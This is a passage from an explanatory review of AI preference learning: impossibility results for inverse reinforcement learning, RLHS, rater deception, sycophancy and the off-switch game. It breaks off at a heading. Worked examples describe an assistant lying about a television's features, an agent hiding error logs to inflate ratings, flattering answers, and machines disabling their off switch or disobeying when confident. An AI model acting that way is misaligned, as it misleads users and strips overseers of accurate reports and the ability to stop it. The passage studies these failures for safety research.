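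For a and b, the distance is greatest when one option is worth 1 and the other −1, so D is 2. A machine that always hands over option a has a regret of 2 if she values b. A machine that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 whichever she values, and no policy guarantees less. The coin toss makes no use of her behaviour, so watching her has not improved the guarantee.

This result is a worst case over all reward functions, including many that no reasonable observer would consider. A machine that assumes people usually pick what they want may infer their preferences very well. The proof shows only that the machine can't learn or check this assumption by watching people.

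### Why simple explanations do not help

Scientists also face endless hypotheses that fit their data, and usually prefer the simplest. Favouring simplicity gets around many impossibility results in machine learning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the version of their argument published later in 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong explain why it doesn't get around this one.

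They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Applying the planner in any compatible pair to its reward function produces the policy π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. One combines the indifferent planner with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Under this second pair, Ruth is perfectly rational and wanted to close the form at exactly twenty to eleven. Given a program for π, either pair takes only a few extra lines of code.

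Negating both the planner and the reward function that a wise observer would settle on leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the new planner minimises whatever the old one maximised and the new reward function is the old one reversed. The two programs differ by only a few characters, so favouring short programs doesn't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Mindermann and Armstrong also claim that the wise observer's pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue for this but call it a conjecture, since they don't prove it. Their main reason is that judgments about what counts as a mistake differ between cultures, between people within a culture, and even with the order of the questions. A sensible pair therefore contains information about whoever is judging, which a programmer couldn't extract from π. They add that thinkers have looked for a simple rule of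 rationality for thousands of years without agreeing on one. The claim also depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the wise observer's pair is written as the single character 0.

If the conjecture is false, the sensible pair might be as short as the absurd ones, but its length still would not single it out, because it would tie with them and with its own opposite.

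### Where the missing assumption could come from

A learner therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake or a real preference, so that it can choose between pairs that predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Their example is a contestant at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, swears, calls himself an idiot, blushes and looks at his feet. Without a normative assumption, all this is just more behaviour to predict. If the learner assumes that signs of shame and regret usually mean that someone has failed to get what he wanted, it can infer that the contestant was trying to spell the word.

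Simplicity helps again here, because assuming that shame means much the same thing on most occasions is simpler than giving each blush its own meaning. But the assumption has to remain evidence, because a machine that aimed to reduce shame could succeed by keeping people away from anything difficult.

Asking people what they want does not remove the ambiguity, because Christiano's table already includes everything a person would say, and speech comes from the planner just as other actions do. If a person picks a and says "I wanted a", an anti-rational planner could have produced both. To learn from her words, the learner has to assume that they usually match her preferences, which is a modest normative assumption that most people would accept. It is harder to say how far to trust her when her statements conflict. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1974 study in which participants disagreed about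 the rational answer to a puzzle about risky choices, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one side.

A better reply is that people manage to infer one another's preferences. Parents can tell when a tired child doesn't really want to go home, and two parents watching the same child will often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not derive from observation alone. This helps preference learning because a machine could learn those assumptions from people's judgments about each other. Its designers would still be deciding to treat those judgments as correct. Agreement is only weak evidence that the judgments are correct, and people do not always agree. In one study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same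 behaviour.

Designers can also limit the planners that the learner considers. Armstrong and Mindermann note that Evans and colleagues allowed for only six kinds of planner, none of them anti-rational, so their method's success is unsurprising. They don't mean this as a criticism, because every method needs some restriction. One proposal is to base the restriction on the assumption that people make the best use of limited time and brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann think a learner could in theory use this assumption to work out which planners are likely, but that doing so seems extremely difficult in practice. The approach would also require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, and they don't believe that they are.

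The AI researcher Rohin Shah, interviewed by Daniel Filan on the podcast *AXRP*, compares the need for such assumptions to the problem of induction. Nobody can prove that the sun will rise tomorrow without assuming that reasonable or simple patterns continue. The comparison makes the theorem less alarming, but it is imperfect. Someone who expects the sun not to rise will find out tomorrow that she was wrong, whereas a learner with the wrong planner and a matching reward function may never make a false prediction.

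### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested how much of this problem deep learning could solve. They represented the planner as a neural network and trained it together with the reward function. They used simulated people with biases such as hyperbolic discounting, who moved around small grid worlds. Because the people were simulated, the researchers knew the true rewards and could check the inferred rewards against them.

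When the researchers trained both parts only to reproduce the behaviour, the problem described by the theorem appeared in practice. Shah told Filan that the inferred reward functions were close to arbitrary, and that a system optimising them earned about zero true reward on average. Optimising a random reward function would have done as well, because the true rewards were fairly symmetric around zero.

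The team then tried two extra assumptions. In one version, they told the learner the true rewards for half the tasks. It learned the planner from those tasks, kept it fixed, and used it to infer the rewards for the other half. In the other, they gave the learner no rewards but first trained the network to plan almost perfectly. They then let it adjust to the simulated people's behaviour, expecting it not to drift all the way to anti-rational planning. Both versions also assume that a person uses the same planner in every task.

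In the experiments, learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated a planner, and using it in place of an exact planning algorithm hurt performance far more than learning the biases helped. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need to combine learning with known facts about human bias. Better networks might reduce the approximation error, but they would not remove the need for an extra assumption.

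Designers rarely know a person's true rewards, even for half of her tasks. Filan suggested approximating them with a method economists use in experiments, which is to pay participants in lottery tickets. For anyone who maximises expected utility, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one. The method works only if people treat probabilities consistently, and they often don't.

Assuming the wrong bias can make a learner much worse at inferring rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares a learner that knows which bias a simulated person has with one that always assumes Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption affected inference far more than which bias the person had, and some biases even made rewards easier to infer when the learner knew about them. In one example, a person in a grid world looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because she never notices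 a distant one. The Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

### How accurate the model of the person must be

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one.

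The pessimistic answer applies to problems where actions vary continuously, such as steering. For any set of observations, Hong and colleagues can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They change the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data, and they doubt that real people behave this way.

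The optimistic answer rests on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that behaviour responds to rewards in a regular way. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never turns her towards vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

where c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward function from another, and the error in the model is the average divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the predicted ones. If c is 1, a model error of 0.05 allows a squared reward error of at most 0.1, and halving the model error halves the limit. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition. But in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, small model errors did not lead to large reward errors. This held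 for simulated biases and for a bias that they derived from real players.

The bound gives researchers a reason to improve their models of people, but they can't use it to check whether they are succeeding. The error in the model is the difference between what a person does, given her true reward function, and what the model predicts she would do given that same function. Nobody can calculate this difference without already knowing her reward function. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, so their bound doesn't address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

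Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines exactly which human errors a learner can tolerate when it has unlimited data. A learner that assumes people are perfectly rational can tolerate none. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate many if it only needs to find the best course of action. It succeeds with anyone who, in every situation, takes each action sometimes and the best action most often, however odd the rest of their behaviour. This condition allows for a lot of carelessness but excludes the predictive mistakes that matter most, such as those that lead someone to pick Y 88 per cent of the time when X is better.

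If the learner has to rank all courses of action correctly, not just find the best one, it can be wrong only about β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this result and notes that the error in β may depend in any way on what the person wants. But the error can't vary between situations, so the guarantee does not cover someone who chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home.

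None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate (how much less a reward counts for each step of delay) or to wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. The 2022 result counts any error in the inferred ranking as a failure, so it leaves open whether a small error in these assumptions does only slight damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the damage can be great. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the error in the discount rate, the inferred function can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal.

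For example, suppose the learner believes that a person values a reward at 90 per cent of its full value if it comes one step later. A loan that gives her 900 now and takes back 1,000 at the next step would then be worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0 to her. It wouldn't affect her behaviour, so the learner can add it to her reward function, at any size, without fitting the data any worse. But if her true figure is 91 per cent, the loan is worth 900 − 910 = −10 to her. A loan a thousand times larger is worth −10,000, enough to outweigh everything she cares about.

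A sensible learner would not invent enormous loans, and Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. The limits would have to exclude the misleading functions but keep the true one. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits best, which rules out such loans and partly explains why they are more optimistic. Skalse and Abate say this assumption is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring reward errors by squared distance, because two functions can be very close by that measure yet rank every policy in opposite orders. Both teams could be right, since inference could often work in practice even if nobody can guarantee it. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a learner could easily assume the wrong discount rate.

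### Unknown beliefs and imperfect demonstrators

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an observer can establish about an AI system whose goal is known but whose beliefs are not. In the paper's example, a medical system has learned exactly how two treatments work in ordinary patients. The observer must predict which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

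Its past behaviour doesn't settle this. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs about how the disease works that both match everything the system has seen. Under one, treatment A succeeds in 20 per cent of the new patients and treatment B in 80 per cent. Under the other, A succeeds in 80 per cent and B in 40 per cent. An observer can't tell which set the system believes, and so can't rule out either choice. In other cases the data do rule out some choices, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact test for when they do.

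The AI example is easier than most human cases. The observer sees how well each outcome serves the system's goal, and the system chooses optimally and is right about the effects of its actions in familiar conditions. A preference learner watching Ruth knows neither her goals nor her beliefs, and moving to Bristol would take her into unfamiliar conditions.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, get a more encouraging result by adding information. They assume that the learner watches several imperfect people and knows an upper limit on how much value each person loses through mistakes. In the case of a and b, suppose that neither value is negative and the two add up to 1. If a person picks a and loses at most 0.2 by doing so, b can be worth no more than 0.6. This rules out the anti-rational explanation, in which b is worth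 1.

Each new person adds such a constraint, and the set of possible reward functions can only shrink. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the constraints can lead to the reward functions that would make an ideal person's behaviour optimal, even if nobody in the data comes close to ideal. This requires enough variety in behaviour across the people observed and tight enough limits on their mistakes. They also give cases in which two standard methods keep a fixed error while the new method's error shrinks towards zero. Their experiments in grid worlds and in language model training agreed with the theory.

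The limits on people's mistakes are normative assumptions expressed as numbers, and they have to be correct. If b is really worth 0.75 and a is worth 0.25, picking a is 0.5 worse than picking b, and a learner that used the limit of 0.2 would rule out the true values. An employer can test robot operators to estimate how far each falls short, but nobody has a comparable test for Ruth's choice of city.

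### Where inferred rewards remain useful

IRL is still useful for predicting and imitating people. A reward function can summarise behaviour compactly and carry over to new situations better than a list of actions, even if it doesn't match what the person really wants. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Google Maps researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and it improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

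Route planning is the kind of domain where Christiano expects error models to work. Drivers have fairly clear aims, they repeat their choices, and a simple account of their mistakes is nearly right. He doubts the same approach would work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, where decisions have consequences far outside any simple domain.

Economists infer preferences from choices in a similar way and rely on the same assumption of rationality. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danes' preferences about cars from their purchases and used the result to simulate the effects of different taxes. It concluded that lower taxes on new cars and higher taxes on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions. If Denmark made the change, the government could check the forecasts of revenue and emissions, but not in the same way whether people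 were better off, because that conclusion depends on treating what they bought as what they wanted.

IRL can also help a system learn what people want when other sources supply the missing information, such as tasks with known rewards, tested limits on people's mistakes, or people's own judgments about which choices they regret. The theorem rules out the most ambitious version, in which a system watches people, works out their values without such help, and pursues those values better than they can. Such a system could predict every evening on which Ruth will close the application form, but those predictions wouldn't show whether it should reopen the form for her.

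## Ratings, approval and orders from people who predict badly

A learner that watches Ruth has to infer what she expects from each option. RLHF and approval-directed systems ask her for a judgement instead, which seems more direct, but people usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, so a rating contains a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the rating will be wrong too, as in the example of options X and Y.

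Unlike the observer in that example, a chat assistant influences what people expect, because they form their expectations partly from what it tells them. Training it for higher ratings can therefore improve its advice, or it can make people expect more from advice that is no better.

### Rating advice before the results are in

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe this problem formally. Let z be the state of mind in which a conversation leaves a person, including what she now believes. Let EU(s, z) be the utility she can expect if the world is really in state s and she acts as someone in state of mind z would. Her foresight value is

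Σ b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

where b(s | z) is the probability that she gives to s after the conversation, and the sum runs over all possible states. An assistant can change z by what it says, so it can change these probabilities without changing the world.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three in the shop has it. Liang and colleagues score buying a set without the feature as −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying the cheapest set with the feature as 1. An honest assistant tells her that none of the three has 8K, and she leaves with 0. A dishonest one tells her that the cheapest set has it. If she is 90 per cent sure of this, her foresight value, which is the value she expects from the purchase, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. She rates the dishonest assistant higher because 0.8 is more than 0, but the television she buys is worth −1 to her.

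Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) postpones the rating. A model of the world simulates what follows from the customer's decision, and the rater sees the result before rating the assistant. The rating now depends on the hindsight value

Σ P(s) · EU(s, z)

where P(s) comes from the model of the world, which has not read the conversation. What the assistant said still affects what the customer buys, as it should, since advice is useful only if it can change decisions. But it no longer affects how likely the television is to have 8K. The dishonest answer scores −1 and the honest one scores 0.

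### Satisfaction and actual benefit

The training experiments used language models in every role. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta, were the assistants, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B acted as the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. Each customer chose among three products described by a price and eight features. The assistant could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. For each kind of task, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons between conversations and kept another 1,200 cases for testing. If the customer bought a product that met the requirement, the benefit score was the lowest price of any product that met it, divided by the price paid.

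After ordinary RLHF, Llama-2-7B received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit to customers was −0.71. After RLHS, the rating was 0.41 and the benefit 0.18. A second training method, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, gave similar results, and the benefit rose from −0.51 to 0.18. RLHF also raised immediate satisfaction and lowered the actual benefit in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

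Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants, both versions of Llama-3-8B, on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked one of them about the products. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

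| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are poor evidence. Participants liked the two assistants about equally, although one left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

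The experiment tested only false beliefs about the world. Participants were given their requirements, so they could not be wrong about what they wanted, and whether a television has 8K is a matter of fact. Ruth's decision is harder to simulate. A simulation might show her with six friends and a shorter commute after two years in Bristol, but she would still have to imagine how that life would feel, which people often do badly. The simulation could also describe her mood, but that would help only if it predicted her feelings better than she does. Two years in Bristol might also change what she wants.

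### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that RLHS can work even with an inaccurate simulation, because the simulation's errors do not depend on what the assistant says. The assistant therefore gains nothing by trying to distort the rater's picture of the outcome. To test this, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own, much smaller model. The benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 that RLHF produced.

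A simulator's errors can still do harm. A rater who relies on a simulation replaces her own forecast errors with the simulator's, and training can exploit those errors even if it doesn't influence them. If the simulator wrongly shows that extended warranties usually pay for themselves, advice to buy one will earn high ratings, and the assistant will learn to give it more often. This was less of a danger in the shop, where the simulator only had to check the product against a list of features.

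A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues show that if it stops after N steps, the comparison between two assistants can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight that each step carries relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the largest possible error is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty, compared with a maximum total reward of 10. The formula covers only what the simulation leaves out, not what it gets wrong. Simulating fifty steps of Ruth's life would make the first error small and probably make the second much larger.

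### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can be wrong about the past as well as the future. Someone who asks a chatbot to research a question sees its answer but not the web pages it read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who judge a system from an incomplete record. Such a rater values each record by averaging over the events she thinks could have produced it. RLHF then trains the system to produce records that look good to her.

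In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because it takes longer to fix. Half of all attempts fail. An empty log could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried. If the rater thinks an empty log has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a failure, she values it at −0.6.

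| What the agent does | True average value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF would train this agent to hide its errors unless the rater thought that more than 83 per cent of empty logs concealed a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent makes the rater overestimate its work by more than the best possible agent would, and so earns a higher score. The opposite problem, overjustification, arises when raters are too suspicious. The agent gives up some real value to stop them underestimating its work, for example by printing a long log that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends her whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

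Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines a rater's record of it, any inferior policy that RLHF prefers to the best one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Telling raters to be more suspicious may therefore replace deceptive inflation with overjustification. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent tended to behave would avoid both, but Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic.

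Even a learner that knows exactly what the rater believes may not be able to correct for those beliefs. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, her rating depends only on the average value of the two cases. An average of 6 is consistent with each being worth 6, but also with success being worth 0 with messages on and 12 with messages off. A learner that guessed the second pair of values would hide errors deliberately. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar identifiability problem in inferring preferences from behaviour.

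In some settings, though, this ambiguity does not exist, and small mistakes about the rater's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about her values. Lang and colleagues tested four simulated cases. Standard RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them, while a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the ratings did not contain enough information to determine which behaviour was best.

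### Answers that people like to hear

Language models often agree with users or flatter them even when the users are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. It is common in personal advice, where someone describing a quarrel gives only her own side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the 11 models it tested affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In its experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship.

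In the 2025 preprint of the study, participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality. They also found them more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return to the model for similar questions, according to Stanford Report (2026). Participants may not have noticed the flattery, since they rated sycophantic and other answers as about equally objective (Fortune, 2026). If RLHF raters react the same way, their ratings will reward sycophancy.

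It is less clear how much sycophancy comes from ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how a particular bias in raters' judgments can lead a reward model to favour agreement over correctness. But evidence from actual ratings is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred answers in three collections of human preference data were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied. The differences were often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

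*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that most sycophancy arises before preference learning, and presents evidence that the two earlier stages, in which models learn to predict text and then to imitate example answers, contribute more. Preference training can also pass on sycophancy without any flattering examples. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained models on neutral comparisons between answers written by pairs of teacher models. The ratio of the two teachers' rates of sycophantic agreement strongly predicted how sycophantic the trained model became.

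Raters' mistakes are therefore probably one of several causes of sycophancy. They matter even if they aren't the main cause, because developers also use ratings to correct a model's faults, and raters who trust flattering answers more are unlikely to correct sycophancy.

### Approval and help for the overseer

An approval-directed system inherits its overseer's forecasts. If she underestimates X, she gives Y the higher rating, and the system chooses Y.

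The overseer considers each action at length before rating it, which helps with mistakes she can correct by thinking. Ruth might notice she had counted a deposit as monthly rent. But Russell could not work out by thinking whether he would like durian, and the academics in the tenure study overestimated how unhappy they would be if they were denied tenure, even though they had presumably thought about it a lot.

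Choosing the highest-rated action also favours actions that the overseer has overrated. Suppose that 100 actions are equally good and that her ratings contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest-rated action will seem about 2.5 points better than it is. With ten actions, the difference is about 1.5 points. A system that considers more actions will therefore disappoint its overseer more, even though her judgement is no worse. RLHF has the same problem, and so does RLHS if its simulator is unreliable.

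Approval direction has one advantage over rating a finished answer. If the overseer sees the proposed action described as "tell Ruth that newcomers to Bristol are never lonely", she can reject it as a lie before Ruth hears it. This works only if the overseer knows, or can find out, that the claim is false.

Other AI systems could help her find out. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question a system about the parts of its work they cannot see, but they describe getting the system to report what it knows in terms people understand as an unsolved problem. Another proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. If one debater claimed that a television had 8K, the other could point to the specification. If an agent had hidden an error, an opponent with access to the original message could show it to the judge.

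Debate is therefore best suited to false beliefs that a judge can check. It could also help with poor planning, for example by showing Ruth that she has put off the application every weekend since March. Future feelings are harder to debate. One system might cite surveys of people who moved to Bristol, while the other reminds her how lonely she was in her first term at university. Ruth would have to decide which better predicts how she would feel, and if she tends to overestimate how long unhappiness lasts, the second debater would have an advantage. The debaters also can't prove whether her distress in the first few months should count against the move, because that depends on what she values as well as on what will happen.

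### The off switch

A person who orders a machine to stop is also making a judgement, and she may be wrong about what the machine would have done for her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple assistance game. A machine is designed to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain whether a possible action would be good or bad for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

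Suppose that the action is worth +4 to her with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Switching off is worth 0. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = 1.0

If it defers to a human who never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine does better by not disabling its off switch whenever the human is rational and the machine is uncertain whether its action would be good or bad for her.

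Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The value of deferring becomes

0.7 × (1 − e) × 4 + 0.3 × e × (−6) = 2.8 − 4.6e

This falls below 1.0 once e exceeds about 39 per cent, and the machine then prefers to act without asking. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, acting is worth 3.5 and deferring is worth 3.8 − 4.1e, so the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. A more confident machine therefore stops deferring at a lower rate of human error. If it is certain that the action is good, it has a reason to disable the switch if there is any chance she will stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where almost nobody would want the child to have an off switch.

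In the paper's model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, following the Boltzmann formula. If β is 0.5, the human wrongly stops the good action 12 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 5 per cent of the time. When the probability that the action is good is 0.7, deferring is worth about 2.4, and the machine defers. When that probability is 0.95, deferring is worth about 3.3 but acting is worth 3.5, so the machine acts without deferring.

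Predictive mistakes produce a different pattern. Suppose the human underestimates the action's value by 5 units, whether the action is good or bad. She expects either −1 or −11 and always stops the machine, so deferring is worth 0 and the machine prefers to act, which is worth 1.0. If she overestimates the value by 7 units, she always allows the action, so deferring is also worth 1.0. The machine then has no reason to disable the switch, but the switch doesn't protect her from the bad action. An underestimate of 3 units does no harm, because she still expects +1 from the good action and −9 from the bad one.

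Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a general formula. If the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of correction

A correction is a human decision that goes against the machine's best guess. Responsiveness measures how quickly, on average, the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its true value rises. Someone who stops every action out of fear has a responsiveness of zero, so the machine can't learn from her decisions and gains nothing by deferring to her.

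The formula suggests that designers could make a machine defer by keeping it uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human's rationality is limited, a machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. But in simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that making it more uncertain made it less useful.

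Even a perfectly rational human may make poor decisions if she lacks information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an assistant that has to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

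| Her system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, she does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and refusing it on version 1.0, which gives an average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which raises the average to 1.75. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make the right decision every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can share everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange short messages, sometimes makes the assistant defer less often.

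### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and decides whether to follow each one. The paper measures the benefit of the robot's independence as the average extra reward it earns compared with always obeying. A robot with a correct model of the human, including how noisy her orders are, does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and strictly better unless she is perfectly rational. The less rational she is, the more the robot can eventually gain, but with noisier orders it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

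The robot's learning method affects how often it obeys. One simple method is to choose the reward function that makes her orders so far most probable. A robot that does this follows her first order if any robot that infers her preferences would. A wrong estimate of β does not change this robot's actions, for the same reason it did not change the ranking of X and Y.

A robot that doesn't know about something its user cares about can do worse than an obedient one. Suppose Ruth asks for a train ticket, and her assistant considers only price and journey time. It might book a cheaper coach instead, not knowing that coaches make her ill. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. They conclude that designers should give robots more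 complex models and make them "err on the side of obedience".

They also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, estimates her preferences from that order alone. If the estimate often fails to explain the order it came from, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. This method improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise.

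The test would not detect a predictive mistake. If someone always underestimates X, her orders fit a reward function in which Y really is better than X. The robot can improve on her orders only by correcting mistakes that its model of her already allows for, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people do not simply make random errors.

### When the machine is the one that is wrong

A machine that overrides people because they make mistakes may itself be mistaken. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 in the off-switch game when the true ones are 0.7 and 0.3, and the human errs 20 per cent of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 3.5 and deferring about 3.0, so it acts. With the true probabilities, acting is worth 1.0 and deferring about 1.9. It would make a similar error if it had the right probabilities but underestimated the human's competence.

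*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this conditional obedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a bug. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey argues that it is a bug. CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for the basic assistance game. Carey points out that people most need an off switch when a system's other safeguards have failed, which is also when its model is most likely to be wrong.

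In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which of the two values the risky action has. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function, so it scores the terrible outcome as +54. A robot with this fault takes the risky action whatever she says, even if she tells it to shut down. It is uncertain about her preferences, as the theory recommends, but the risky action scores higher under every possibility it considers. It therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

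Carey then considers a robot that must shut down when told to, whatever its reward function. The human can ask for the safe action and press the switch if the robot does anything else. She earns 1 in the 90 per cent of games where the robot works properly and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. Her protection now depends on one small piece of code, which is easier to check than the robot's whole model of what people want. But if a faulty robot can reach the risky action by a route on which the switch does not work, it will do so, and she will suffer the same losses as before.

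A reliable switch also does not improve the judgement of the person using it. If Ruth tells her assistant to withdraw the application because she expects years of loneliness, an assistant that always obeys will do so, even if she would have had friends by spring.

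## Values that are not settled

If Ruth is wrong about whether she would be lonely in Bristol, her assistant can give her a better forecast. But the forecast will settle her decision only if she also knows how much her friends and her work matter to her, and there are several reasons why she might not.

Her values may change over time, so that she gives one answer throughout this year and a different one, just as firmly, in five years. Or she may have had no view until the assistant asked, and then formed one that depended on the wording of the question. She may also fully understand both lives and still rank neither above the other. In these three cases her values are unsettled. In a fourth case she has a settled value but doesn't yet know what it is, as Russell doesn't yet know whether he likes durian.

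The assistant can partly separate these cases by looking at when her answers vary. If they change with the wording of the questions on a single afternoon, she is probably forming them as she responds. If they are consistent within each year but drift over several years, her values are probably changing. If she still can't choose after the Bristol employer adds £500 to the salary, she may have no ranking to report. But if a month in Bristol leaves her with a firm view, she may have discovered a value she already had, or the experience may have created it.

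### Preferences that depend on the question

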